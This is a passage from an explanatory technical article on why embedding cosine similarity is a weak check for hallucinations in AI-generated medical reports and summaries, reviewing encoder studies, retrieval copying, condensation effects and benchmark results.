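The final encoder got 99.6% right on the ten-attribute test. Its similarity scores also fell as the difference in severity grew: 0.51 between trace and mild findings, 0.26 between trace and moderate, and 0.11 between trace and severe. Descriptions of the same side were now closer than descriptions of opposite sides, even when size, severity or number also changed. The developers generated these test descriptions artificially, in much the same way as the training examples, so the test was probably easier than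 real reports would be.

The improvement was less even on real reports. The developers searched a public collection with 17 short descriptions of findings and looked at the top ten results for each. None of the results stated that the finding was absent, compared with 17.1% for the original encoder. But in a small set of searches that specified a side, 12.7% of the top ten results were about the wrong side, compared with 3.6% for a competing encoder, zembed-1. The last stage of training also reduced accuracy on an older size test from 99.8% to 70.7%, so improving accuracy on one attribute can reduce it on another.

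QureRadEmbed's developers also trained it to rank descriptions correctly, which does not produce a usable threshold. They give the example of a correct match scoring 0.89 and a near miss scoring 0.88. A search engine would succeed by ranking the correct match first, but a check with a threshold of 0.85 would pass both. Even an encoder that recognizes every wrong side would need a wide enough gap between the scores of correct and incorrect descriptions to set a threshold between them.

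### Cosine is symmetric, but support is not

The cosine of two sentence embeddings is the same in either order, because a·b = b·a, but whether the notes support the report depends on which sentence is in which document. Suppose the notes contain "She received ceftriaxone for pneumonia and developed a rash" and the report contains "She received ceftriaxone for pneumonia". The notes support the report. If we swap the two sentences, the report includes a rash that is not in the notes. The cosine is the same in both cases, so no threshold can pass the supported sentence and flag the unsupported one.

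An unsupported detail can lower a sentence's cosine similarity to its source only slightly. Suppose, as a simplification, that the source sentence's embedding has length 1 and the detail adds a vector of length 0.3 at a right angle to it. The new embedding has a length of √(1 + 0.09) = 1.044, and its cosine with the source is 1/1.044 = 0.96. The added vector would need a length of about 0.62 to bring the cosine down to 0.85. Real encoders don't combine details this simply, but the calculation shows why a long supported sentence can still score high when it contains a short invention. The hospital course for the man with cholangitis contained this kind of error, giving the wrong reason for an intubation that did take place.

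The same thing happens with whole reports. When QureRadEmbed's developers added n findings to a report that already had k, they set the target similarity at k/(k + n). Adding one invented finding to a report with nine real ones therefore gives a target of 0.9, and adding one to a report with 19 real ones gives 0.95. These targets only determine how the encoder should rank reports, and the actual cosines can differ. But they reflect the fact that one invented finding lowers similarity less when more of the report is correct.

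A program can make the comparison partly directional by choosing which sentences need a match. The basic check requires a match in the reference report for every sentence in the generated report. QureRadEmbed's developers tested a score that also requires a match in the generated report for every abnormal finding in the reference, and the program keeps the lower of the two results. This can catch an extra sentence, but catching an extra detail inside a sentence still depends on cosine similarity, which is the same whichever of the two sentences contains the detail.

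### Accurate copies from another patient's report

A sentence copied word for word from a source has a cosine similarity of 1 with it, even if the source describes a different patient. Such copying can happen when a system retrieves reports on similar patients to help the model write a new one. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) measured how often findings from the retrieved reports ended up in the new report.

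The experiment used 500 chest X-ray studies from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of de-identified hospital images and reports. Of these, 100 were test cases and the other 400, all from different patients, were the retrieval pool. For each test image, a program compared image embeddings and fetched the reports on the three most similar studies. LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model that reads images and text, then wrote one report from the image alone, one from the image and the retrieved reports, and one from the image and three reports chosen to conflict with it.

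A labelling program checked each text for 14 types of finding. Idoko and colleagues counted a finding as a retrieval-induced hallucination if it appeared in the generated report and in at least one retrieved report, but not in the radiologist's own report on the image. This differs from the usual meaning of "hallucination" in source checking, because the retrieved text does contain the finding, but the finding belongs to another patient.

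| Reports given to the model | Share of reports with a finding absent from the radiologist's report | Share with a retrieval-induced hallucination | Clinical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.201 |
| Three similar | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.402 |
| Three conflicting | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.043 |

Clinical F1 combines the share of generated findings that were correct with the share of the radiologist's findings that the model included. Retrieving similar reports doubled this score, and in 55 of the 100 cases it recovered a correct finding that the model had missed from the image alone. Retrieval also put another patient's finding into 76 of the 100 reports.

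Some of this overlap could be chance, since three full reports mention many findings. To check, Idoko and colleagues compared the reports written from the image alone with the retrieved reports, which the model had not been given. The rate was 0.18, far below 0.76 and 0.98. The wording was also evidence of copying. When the model was given similar reports, 95% of the generated texts contained a run of at least eight words that appeared in a retrieved report but not in the radiologist's. The median longest run was 17 words, and the longest was 70. One copied phrase was "right breast is absent", a fact about another patient's surgical history.

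Idoko and colleagues did not run a similarity check on the finished sentences. If a program had compared them with the retrieved reports, a false sentence copied in full from one of those reports would have received the highest possible score, above a correct sentence in the model's own words.

Idoko and colleagues tested whether retrieval similarity could predict when retrieval would lead to a hallucination. This is the cosine between the test image and the retrieved studies, so it does not directly measure how close report sentences are to their sources. The closest retrieved study was slightly more similar on average when retrieval led to a hallucination (0.9439) than when it did not (0.9413). When they divided the 100 cases into four equal groups from lowest to highest similarity, the hallucination rates were 0.80, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.84.

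The top similarities all fell between 0.860 and 0.979, so nearly every retrieved study looked close. Idoko and colleagues attribute this to the image embeddings, which depend more on anatomy and how the X-ray was taken than on disease. Of the 28 test images with no labelled disease, 24 retrieved at least one report with an abnormality, so ordinary retrieval could supply another patient's abnormal findings for a healthy patient's X-ray.

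The evidence is too weak to support the abstract's conclusion that filters based on embedding similarity "cannot work". Each group had only 25 cases, so the difference between 0.60 and 0.84 is six reports. The study also used only one retriever and one general-purpose model, which missed most of the real findings. It does show that a high top similarity gave no useful reassurance in this sample.

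Idoko and colleagues then simulated a filter based on disease. It kept a retrieved report only if its findings overlapped enough with those of the test case, using Jaccard overlap of findings rather than words. With a minimum overlap of 0.2, the average number of unsupported findings in the retrieved reports fell 61%, from 2.18 to 0.84, and the reports still covered 60% of the correct findings. Keeping only the most similar report left an average of 0.99 unsupported findings and covered 33% of the correct ones.

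The filter used the correct findings from the radiologist's report, which a real system would not have yet. Filtering by agreement with those findings removes disagreement almost by definition. When Idoko and colleagues replaced the correct findings with the model's own reading of the image, coverage fell to 16%. A working version would need a separate program that can recognize disease in the X-ray. The simulation measured only what the filter would pass on, and the model did not write new reports from that material.

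A system that fetches notes by patient identifier, like the one in the London hospitals, avoids other patients' reports as long as the identifiers are correct. It can still copy an old finding into a new report. For example, it may copy "The patient has a chest drain" word for word from a note written before the drain was removed, and the similarity score would again be 1.

### Replacing a report with its nearest match

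The pathology system in *Automated Histopathology Report Generation via Pyramidal Feature Extraction* replaces the diagnosis it generates with the nearest training report if the cosine similarity between the two is above 0.85. A pathologist wrote that training report about another patient's tissue sample.

The developers assume that a close match means the training data contains a reliable report for the case. The matched report may well be correct about its own patient, but the rule helps only if the report is also correct about the new patient, and similar wording cannot establish that. The reports follow a standard format that gives the organ, the type of biopsy and the diagnosis, so two prostate reports can share most of their words but give different cancer grades.

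The developers' examples contain differences of this size. In one, the system gave a prostate cancer a Gleason score of 6, while the pathologist gave it 7. The Gleason score grades how abnormal the tissue looks and helps decide treatment. In another example, the system reported an invasive breast cancer when the pathologist had found only cancer confined to the milk ducts.

If the system writes Gleason 6 for a Gleason 7 cancer, the closest training report is likely to be another Gleason 6, so the replacement repeats the wrong grade in a pathologist's words. The rule can also introduce an error into a correct report. If the system correctly describes a rare tumour but the closest training report describes a common one in the same organ, the rule replaces the right diagnosis with the wrong one when the cosine similarity is above 0.85. The developers acknowledge that the rule may suppress valid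 rare diagnoses.

The system came eighth of 24 teams in an international competition. But 30% of the score came from embedding similarity with the pathologist's report, and a nearly correct diagnosis can get much of the similarity score that a correct one would. The developers did not compare results with and without the replacement rule, so its effect on the number of wrong diagnoses is unknown.

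## Why can a true statement score low?

A true sentence gets a low similarity score when no single source sentence is close to it, even if the notes as a whole support every word. Summaries are especially prone to this because they put several facts into fewer words. Suppose a patient's notes contain these three sentences, written on different days:

- Blood cultures grew E. coli.
- She received ceftriaxone for ten days.
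- Her fever had gone by day three.

The statement "E. coli bloodstream infection treated with ten days of ceftriaxone, with no fever from day three" in the report is accurate, but each source sentence covers only about a third of it, so its similarity to any one of them can be low.

### How merging facts lowers the score

A simplified model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let each fact have an embedding of length 1, let any two facts have a cosine of ρ, and let the embedding of the merged sentence be the sum of k facts, r = f₁ + … + fₖ. The product of r with one of the facts is

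r·f₁ = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

because f₁ contributes 1 and each of the other facts contributes ρ. The length of r follows in the same way, from k products of a fact with itself and k(k − 1) products of two different facts:

|r|² = k + k(k − 1)ρ = k(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Dividing the product by the length gives the cosine:

cos(r, f₁) = √((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k)

With ρ = 0.3, the similarity score is 0.81 for two facts and 0.73 for three. Both are below a threshold of 0.85, so the program would flag the sentence although every fact in it is true. The more alike the facts are, the less the score falls:

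| Facts in the sentence | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

Under the same formula, a sentence that combines a true fact with an invented one also scores 0.81 if the two facts have a cosine of 0.3. The highest cosine therefore can't distinguish this sentence from one that combines two true facts.

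At least in this model, the second-highest cosine can distinguish a sentence that combines two true facts from one that is half invented. The sentence with two true facts has a cosine of 0.81 with each of two source sentences. The half-invented sentence also has one match at 0.81, but its next best match, another fact from the notes, is at only 0.37. This is a reason to check several matches for a flagged sentence, not just the closest.

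Real encoders process all the words of a sentence at once rather than simply adding facts together, so word order and the links between words also affect the embedding. The additive model explains why the score falls, but finding out how far it falls requires measurements.

### Measured effects of condensation

Foland (2025), in *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization*, measured how similarity falls as summaries get shorter. The 456 test passages were general text, including news, fiction and school science books, and most were 200 to 500 words long. A language model summarized each passage in about 200 words, cut that summary to 75 words or fewer, and then cut it again to a single sentence. Foland used the small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to compare every version with the original passage.

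Halving the length of a summary multiplied the cosine by about 0.86 on average. A summary half as long as the original scored about 0.86, one a quarter as long 0.74, and one an eighth as long 0.63. At that rate, the average summary scores below 0.85 when it is shorter than about 48% of the original. The cosine fell less with all-mpnet-base-v2, where Foland's figures work out to a factor of about 0.89 for each halving.

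These comparisons cover whole texts and include any mistakes the summarizing model made, but they allow a rough estimate for patient summaries. In the data that Hegselmann and colleagues used, the source text averaged 552 words and the doctor's summary 113. If Foland's rate applied to clinical text, a typical summary would have a cosine of about 0.71 with its source even if it contained no errors.

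Foland also tested whether the encoder was reacting to length or to lost content. A language model paraphrased 490 paragraphs, making some versions longer and others shorter. The paraphrases usually scored above 0.9, and the score hardly changed as long as the length stayed near the original. No single embedding dimension correlated above 0.45 with relative length. Foland concludes that length alone is unlikely to shift the cosine much with this encoder.

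The score falls mainly because a summary leaves things out. That is reasonable for a measure of resemblance, but it is a problem when checking a summary against its source, because an omission is not a hallucination.

Foland's own metric, NOIR, corrects for this by dividing the logarithm of the length ratio by the logarithm of the cosine:

NOIR = ln(summary length / source length) / ln(cosine)

NOIR gives 4.6 to both a half-length summary with a cosine of 0.86 and a quarter-length summary with a cosine of 0.74, so the shorter one isn't penalized for its length. A half-length summary with a cosine of 0.80 gets 3.1. When one person ranked 15 summaries by quality, that ranking had a correlation of only 0.36 with NOIR's. The length correction also doesn't address false statements, since a wrong dose that barely changes the cosine barely changes NOIR.

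### Encoders that react to length

With some encoders, text length itself affects cosine similarity. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut each of 20,000 comments from two political Reddit forums to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words and calculated the average cosine similarity between different comments at each length. With the encoder BGE, the average rose from 0.45 at 10 words to 0.61 at 150. With all-mpnet-base-v2, it stayed between 0.13 and 0.15 and showed no steady trend.

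The experiment suggests that with BGE, a terse line such as "Afebrile, eating well" could score lower than the same facts in a full sentence. A threshold chosen on long sentences would then flag too many short ones. The experiment didn't test this directly, because it compared comments with one another rather than short clinical sentences with their sources.

Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, offer an explanation. Many models represent a text by averaging the vectors of its tokens. Suppose every token vector consists of a component common to all texts plus a part that varies at random. Averaging n tokens leaves the common component as it is and shrinks the varying part by a factor of √n, so long texts end up closer together whatever they are about. For two unrelated texts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine is roughly

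1/√((1 + c/m)(1 + c/n))

where c is larger when the varying part is large compared with the common component. If c is 10, two texts of 10 tokens have an expected cosine of 0.50, a text of 10 tokens and one of 100 have 0.67, and two texts of 100 have 0.91.

Mitra and Kumar reproduced the effect with random vectors instead of text. They also found it in language models that processed computer code and translated sentences. It almost disappeared in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, when they averaged its token vectors. They attribute this to CLIP's contrastive training, which leaves a smaller common component. Sentence encoders are also trained contrastively, so the effect should usually be weak in them, but Liu and Shu's result for BGE shows that it can persist.

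Encoders also differ in how much similarity they assign to unrelated texts. Random pairs of Reddit comments had an average cosine of 0.11 with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 0.52 with BGE. This affects condensation because two facts about the same patient will usually be at least as similar as two random comments. If ρ is above 0.5 with BGE, a sentence that merges two facts scores 0.87 or more in the simplified model and passes a threshold of 0.85. The same sentence fails with an encoder that gives the two facts a cosine of 0.3.

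### A short sentence against a long passage

Cosine is symmetric, so the condensation formula also applies when a short report sentence is compared with a long source passage. If the passage contains ten facts with ρ = 0.3 and the report sentence states one of them, the cosine is √(3.7/10) = 0.61. A program that compares report sentences with whole passages could therefore flag a sentence that the model copied word for word. In the trial reports that Liang and colleagues compared by passage, supported items had a median similarity of only 0.49.

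Sadat, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *DELUCIONQA*, described this problem in an early test of similarity checks on retrieved text. A language model answered questions about a Jeep from passages of its owner's manual, and crowd workers marked which answer sentences the passages supported. The team noticed that the cosine may be low when an answer sentence merges several source sentences, or when it repeats only part of a long one. They designed a second measure, the overlap ratio, for both cases:

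1. Align the two sentences so that they share as many words as possible in the same order.
2. Add up the words in the shared phrases, ignoring short phrases, which may consist only of common words such as "the".
3. Divide the total by the number of words in the shorter sentence.

Dividing by the length of the shorter sentence solves the length problem. Suppose a report has "She received ceftriaxone for ten days" and the source has "She received ceftriaxone for ten days and her fever had gone by day three". All six words of the report sentence are in the shared phrase, so the ratio is 6/6 = 1, however much the source sentence adds.

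On 671 test answers, the overlap ratio had an average F1 score of 71.1%, compared with 69.5% for cosine similarity. F1 combines the share of labels that are right with the share of cases found, and the average is over hallucinated and supported answers. The two methods scored about the same on hallucinated answers, at 63.9% and 63.8%. The whole gain came from supported answers, where overlap scored 78.3% and cosine 73.6%. This is consistent with the overlap ratio identifying supported text that cosine similarity misses, but the difference is small and the test used car manuals rather than patient records.

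The overlap ratio has a serious weakness of its own, because a false statement can score high. If the source sentence gives the dose as 2.5 mg, "He takes 25 mg of warfarin a day" still shares the phrase "mg of warfarin a day" with it. That is five of its eight words, or 0.63, well above the threshold of 0.1 that worked best in the study.

Shortening the source text is another option. *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (2023) compared a broad set of automatic metrics with human annotations of summaries for patients with HIV. Most metrics agreed best with the annotations when applied to one summary sentence at a time, with only a small amount of relevant source text.

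### Different words for the same thing

Doctors abbreviate heavily, and a report may spell out what the notes abbreviate or the reverse. General encoders often fail to connect the two forms. These are further results from the test that Spaanderman and colleagues ran on short phrases before choosing an encoder:

| Pair | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | all-mpnet-base-v2 | embeddinggemma-300m-medical |
|---|---|---|---|
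| Renal cell carcinoma / RCC | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Congestive heart failure / CHF | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Gastro-intestinal stromal tumour / GIST | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Arm / Upper extremity | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Bladder / Head-and-neck | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, "renal cell carcinoma" is less similar to its abbreviation, "RCC", than "bladder" is to "head-and-neck". The medical encoder scores the abbreviations much higher, but it also gives "bladder" and "head-and-neck" 0.77, higher than any of the three abbreviations. A threshold low enough to accept "RCC" would therefore also accept the wrong body part.

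These are bare phrases, and the other words in a full sentence would reduce the effect. A developer can also expand abbreviations before computing the embeddings. This needs care, because "MS" in a patient's notes may stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis.

Rewording for patients can also lower a true statement's score. A letter that replaces "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack" and "dyspnoea" with "shortness of breath" deliberately uses different words from the notes. Hegselmann and colleagues tested a method that extracts the medical terms from a patient summary and flags those with no match in the doctors' text. When they added embeddings to recognize equivalent terms, precision on doctor-written summaries rose only from 7.4% to 8.0%, so about 92 of every 100 flags were still wrong. Rewording probably accounts for some of these errors, though the method compared single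 terms, not sentences.

### Conclusions that the source never puts into words

Clinicians also write down things that nobody said. The strict and lenient judges in *Beyond Literal Summarization* checked SOAP notes, which record the patient's account, the examination findings, the assessment and the plan.

The one conversation that the paper includes in full shows how much a sound note can differ from its source. A man describes a burning pain in his upper stomach that "goes up into my chest", and the note records pain that radiates retrosternally. He takes Zestril, and the note lists lisinopril, the same drug under its generic name. The doctor orders a test for H. pylori, a bacterium that can cause ulcers, but never names a diagnosis, while the note gives the diagnosis as peptic ulcer disease. The strict judge marked all three as hallucinations.

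The note also includes a plan to treat the patient without penicillin if the test is positive. The doctor never mentions antibiotics. The plan combines the patient's penicillin allergy, mentioned earlier in the conversation, with the medical knowledge that the usual treatment includes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. A similarity check compares the plan with one sentence at a time, and no sentence in the conversation closely matches it. The more lenient judge could accept the plan because its instructions let it combine facts from different parts of the note and it could use a medical knowledge base.

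Accepting inference also has risks. The same note gives the man's age as 54 and his smoking history as 15 pack-years, equivalent to a pack a day for 15 years. But the conversation doesn't include his age, and he says only that he smoked for about fifteen years, not how many cigarettes he smoked a day.

The paper didn't test embeddings, but its examples suggest that similarity would often score an unsupported statement above a true one. "A 15 pack-year history" is close in wording to "smoked for about fifteen years" but means something different. "Lisinopril" and "Zestril" are the same drug, but their similarity would be low unless the encoder has learned this.

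### Support that the program never compared

Some checkers search the record separately for each report sentence, and a true sentence can score low because the search missed the passage that supports it. Fixing this requires a better search, because changing the threshold or encoder can't match the sentence to a passage that wasn't retrieved.

A true statement can also score low because the source doesn't support it. Of the 286 hallucinations that Hegselmann and colleagues counted in doctors' own summaries, 271 had no support in the source and 15 contradicted it. The doctors may have taken the unsupported facts from another section of the record, known them without writing them down, or changed the plan shortly before discharge.

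*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in summaries of cancer research. The hallucination rate was 40.6% for plain-language summaries written by people and 9.6% for scientific summaries written by language models.

The study used language models instead of embeddings. The models extracted 19,646 facts from 226 summaries, and a panel of five models checked each fact against the title and abstract of the original article. A fact counted as a hallucination if at least three of the five found no support for it. The panel agreed fairly well with human experts (kappa 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), and better than the experts agreed with one another (0.43).

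The model-written summaries covered articles on prostate cancer and were for specialists, while the human-written ones came from another collection, covered cancer research more widely and were for the general public. Because of these differences, the figures don't show that people invent more than models do. Stenzl and colleagues think the gap arose mainly because the human writers added context and explanations to help lay readers. An explanation of what a tumour marker is, for instance, may be correct and useful without appearing in the abstract.

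The writers may also have used the rest of the article, which the panel did not see. These were summaries of research, not patients' records, but a patient letter that explains a diagnosis adds the same kind of material, and a similarity check would have no source sentence to match it with.

### Why a higher score can mean more copying

A sentence copied from the notes scores 1, while an accurate sentence that merges two facts may score 0.81. If developers choose prompts or training examples by their average similarity to the source, they will tend to favour systems that copy more and condense less. Foland suggests filtering model-written summaries by a score and training new models on those that pass. NOIR rewards brevity, but a filter based on the plain cosine would tend to keep long summaries that reuse the source's wording.

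Other automatic metrics have the same tendency. *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics* found that metrics developed without clinical text correlated well with the human annotations of hospital summaries, but relied too much on how much of the summary was copied. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024), a thesis on the same task, found that a simple count of the summary's words that also appear in the source added useful information to other metrics. Copying is therefore a real but crude sign of support, because a model that stays close to the notes has fewer chances to invent something.

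It is no guarantee, though. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) collected human judgments on 1,600 summaries of general text made up of copied sentences, and looked for five types of error in them. Copying can mislead because a sentence may depend on the one before it. Suppose the notes contain these two passages:

- She takes apixaban for atrial fibrillation.
- She took ibuprofen for her knee. It caused a stomach bleed, so we stopped it.

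If a report copies "She takes apixaban for atrial fibrillation. It caused a stomach bleed, so we stopped it", both sentences get a perfect score. The next doctor also learns from them that the patient no longer takes her anticoagulant.

### Checking a flagged sentence

A low score doesn't tell a clinician whether the model condensed the notes or made something up. Three steps will usually settle it:

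1. Split the sentence into atomic claims, each containing a single fact. Systems such as VeriFact do this automatically.
2. Search the full record for each claim, not just the passages that the program retrieved. Try the abbreviation as well as the full term, and the brand name of a drug as well as the generic one.
3. Read the matches in context, and check that the patient, date, dose, side and any negation agree with the claim.

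The sentence about the E. coli infection contains three obvious claims: the culture result, the ten days of ceftriaxone and the end of the fever. It also contains a fourth, that the ceftriaxone was for the E. coli infection. Links like this can easily be lost when a sentence is split into claims. For the man with cholangitis, the septic shock and the breathing tube would each pass if checked separately, although the link between them was wrong.

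If the record supports all four claims, the flag was a false alarm caused by condensation. If the notes show she received a different antibiotic, the sentence contains a hallucination. If the record has nothing about an antibiotic, the clinician has to ask the team that treated her or remove the claim.

The clinicians in the VeriFact study needed about two and a half minutes per judgment, so checking the four claims would take around ten minutes, even if the sentence turned out to be correct.

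## How well does the score separate supported from unsupported text in tests?

In most tests, supported and unsupported text get similar scores, so a threshold that catches most hallucinations also flags most of the supported text. Results depend heavily on where the hallucinations came from. Similarity easily detects an answer that belongs to a different question, but it does little better than chance on many errors that language models make on their own. Much of the evidence comes from general text or medical research, and only a few tests used clinical notes.

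### Explanations compared with trial reports

Liang and colleagues ran one of the largest medical tests as part of their study of risk of bias in 97 clinical trials. GPT-5 judged whether the retrieved passages supported each answer, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was used to measure how similar the explanation was to those passages.

The supported items' median similarity of 0.49 was only slightly above the 0.46 of the rest. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference, because the reported test statistic implies roughly 20,000 items, and in a sample of that size even a tiny difference is statistically significant. A better guide to its usefulness is the rank-biserial correlation, which was 0.17. This is the probability that a random supported item outscores a random unsupported one, minus the probability of the reverse. If there are no ties, the two probabilities add up to 1, so the first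 is

(1 + 0.17)/2 = 0.585

A supported item scores higher than an unsupported one about 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers often report this probability as the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots the share of hallucinations caught against the share of supported items wrongly flagged at every possible threshold.

The AUC also gives a rough idea of what a threshold could achieve. Suppose the scores of supported and unsupported items follow bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart. Then

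AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUC of 0.585 gives a d of about 0.30, and the possible thresholds look like this:

| Unsupported items caught | Supported items flagged by mistake |
|---|---|
| 50% | 38% |
| 80% | 70% |
| 95% | 91% |

The real scores may not follow bell curves, but no threshold can do well when the curves are this close together.

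Average similarity was highest for supported items, lower for contradicted ones, and lowest for those the judge couldn't find in the passages. This fits the expectation that a contradiction is closer to its source than an invented statement about a new subject.

The study is limited as evidence about patient reports because the explanations concern research methods and all the trials came from a single review of mental health programmes in low- and middle-income countries. The labels came from a language model that had also written a third of the explanations. They also depended on how much text the model was given, as it found far more hallucinations with one passage per item than with five. Random mistakes in the labels would make the two groups look more alike than they are, so the true separation may be somewhat better.

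The encoder may also have truncated the passages. Each was 1,400 characters long, so if Liang and colleagues kept the encoder's default input limit, the last 200 or so characters of a typical passage had no effect on the score.

### Swapped answers, planted errors and natural errors

Sinha used conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds, to catch about 95% of the hallucinations in four sets of general text. The score gave equal weight to embedding similarity, an entailment model's output and a word-by-word comparison with the source.

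| Test set | Origin of the errors | Hallucinations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Sinha swapped answers between questions | 96% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT wrote wrong answers on request | 95% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Six language models made them during ordinary tasks | 95% | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 made them while writing biographies | 97% | 50% |

On HaluEval, embedding similarity alone also had a false alarm rate of 100%, both with the encoder BGE and with a much larger one from OpenAI, so the mixture did not cause the poor result.

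The swapped answers were easy to detect because they belonged to other questions. They averaged 0.49 on Sinha's scale, where a higher number means a more likely hallucination. The correct answers averaged 0.11, and the two groups' scores did not overlap. A language model that summarizes a patient's notes rarely makes this kind of error.

Sinha describes the HaluEval errors as real hallucinations, but ChatGPT produced them to order. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, describe how they did it:

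1. They gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and a relevant text, and told it to write a wrong answer that sounded plausible.
2. They repeated this with a different style of instruction to get a second wrong answer.
3. They asked ChatGPT to pick the correct answer from the two, although both were wrong, and kept the one it chose.

The false alarm rate of 100% comes from a test that its developers made difficult on purpose, so it doesn't indicate how often a similarity check would fail on a model's ordinary mistakes. One example in the instructions changes "U.S. Highway 60" to "U.S. Highway 70", and the last step in building the test favours wrong answers that look right. ChatGPT itself classified only 63% of the question-answering examples correctly.

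RAGTruth is better evidence on that point, because its errors arose while models were answering questions, summarizing texts and describing data. The threshold caught 95% of the hallucinated responses but also flagged 88% of the supported ones. Flagging 95% of all responses at random would have done almost as well. The test had only 65 supported responses, so the actual false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 77% to 95%. For summaries alone, the measured rate was 90%.

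WikiBio's result of 50% was the best of the three sets with errors written by language models. It is very uncertain, though, because about 92% of the 238 biographies contained hallucinations, leaving only about 19 without any.

Sinha also reports that the score's direction reversed between datasets, with hallucinations scoring higher than supported text on WikiBio but not on HaluEval. The study's averages contradict this, because hallucinations scored higher on both. They averaged 0.162 on WikiBio, compared with 0.066 for supported text, and 0.332 on HaluEval, compared with 0.302. The gap was about three times as wide on WikiBio.

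The wider gap probably reflects cruder errors. Sinha read 30 examples from each set and found that 73% of the WikiBio hallucinations were invented biographical facts, such as awards the person never won. On HaluEval, 87% were subtle rewordings or inferences. This is the strongest argument for using similarity as a check, because it suggests that gross fabrications move text away from its source.

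Sinha argues that embeddings will detect fewer hallucinations as models improve, because better models make more plausible mistakes. That may be true, but comparing WikiBio with HaluEval can't show it, because ChatGPT was told to make its errors in HaluEval plausible. In RAGTruth, where the models had no such instructions, false alarm rates were similar for OpenAI's models (89%), Mistral (88%) and the older Llama 2 (86%).

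### The same test with an LLM judge

The HaluEval errors are hard to detect by similarity, but a language model can recognize many of them. Sinha gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the source and the response and asked for a one-word verdict. It caught 67% of the hallucinations with a false alarm rate of 7%. (The paper's appendix gives 11%. With about 100 supported responses in the test, the margin of error covers both figures.)

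Sinha required the other methods to catch 95% of hallucinations, but the judge caught fewer, so the two false alarm rates aren't directly comparable. Sinha therefore lowered the target for embeddings to 67%, and the embeddings' false alarm rate was still about 78%. Flagging two thirds of the responses at random would have produced fewer false alarms.

A score can do worse than random flagging if the errors are closer to the source than the correct answers. Li and colleagues' test design may have contributed to this. They allowed a wrong answer to be about five words longer than the right one, which may be a single word, such as "Conservative". The extra words could bring the wrong answer closer to a long source text.

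If these rates applied to a set of clinical reports with 100 sentences, ten of them hallucinated, both methods would catch about seven of the ten. The judge would also flag about six supported sentences, and the similarity check about 70. Clinicians in the VeriFact study needed two and a half minutes per judgment. At that rate, reviewing all the judge's flags would take about half an hour, and reviewing all the similarity check's flags would take more than three hours. The rates come from general text written to deceive a language model, so the difference on clinical reports could be much smaller.

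### How close convincing medical errors are to the truth

Similarity would be especially misleading if the most convincing errors were also the closest to the correct answer. In *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a small effect of this kind. They used questions and answers based on medical research abstracts and had a language model write 50 wrong answers to each question. They then grouped the wrong answers by meaning and measured how close each group was to the correct answer.

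Groups with answers that fooled other language models had an average cosine similarity of 0.715 with the correct answer, compared with 0.696 for groups that fooled none. The difference of 0.019 is statistically significant but too small for a threshold to separate the two kinds of error.

Pandit and colleagues measured closeness to the correct answer instead of to a source, and many of their wrong answers would not count as hallucinations if checked against a source. About 76% of the errors in the finished collection are misreadings of the question. In their example, a question about whether vitamin C helps patients with sepsis survive is paired with an answer about what vitamin C does in the body. A source could easily support that answer, even though it is irrelevant to the question.

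### An AUC below 0.5

In one general test, the score did worse than chance. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) had the language model LLaMA-2-7B answer questions about Wikipedia passages, including some that the passages couldn't answer. Another small model, Mistral-7B, judged whether the passage supported each response. On 5,000 test responses, the highest cosine similarity had an AUC of 0.41.

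If higher similarity was meant to indicate support, an AUC of 0.41 means that a random supported response outscored a random unsupported one only 41% of the time. The score still contains some information, because a developer who knew about the problem in advance could flag the most similar responses instead and get an AUC of 0.59.

However, the paper doesn't specify the direction of the score. If the program treated higher similarity as a sign of hallucination, the AUC of 0.41 is for the reversed check. The usual check, which treats lower similarity as the sign, would then have an AUC of 0.59, almost the same as in the test on trial reports.

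It is also unclear whether the test compared responses with their source passages. Salehmohamed and colleagues describe the similarity methods as answer matching, which suggests that they compared the responses with known correct answers instead. The labels do seem to contain a real pattern, because a classifier that used LLaMA's internal activations predicted them with an AUC of 0.86. The similarity result is a reason to doubt similarity as a general-purpose detector, but it is weak evidence that higher similarity indicates hallucination.

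### Notes written from medical conversations

The test closest to actual clinical use is in *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, by BN, Shing and colleagues at Amazon (2025). They ran several detectors on notes of conversations between clinicians and patients. Their similarity check follows the basic algorithm, with a threshold of 0.75.

To plant errors, a language model picked facts from a note, such as the patient's knee pain, and rewrote the transcript so that nobody mentioned them. The note stayed the same, so it now contained statements without support. Medical scribes checked the 570 rewritten transcripts. For natural errors, four language models wrote notes from the conversations, and clinical experts marked the statements that were invented, inferred or based on a misunderstanding.

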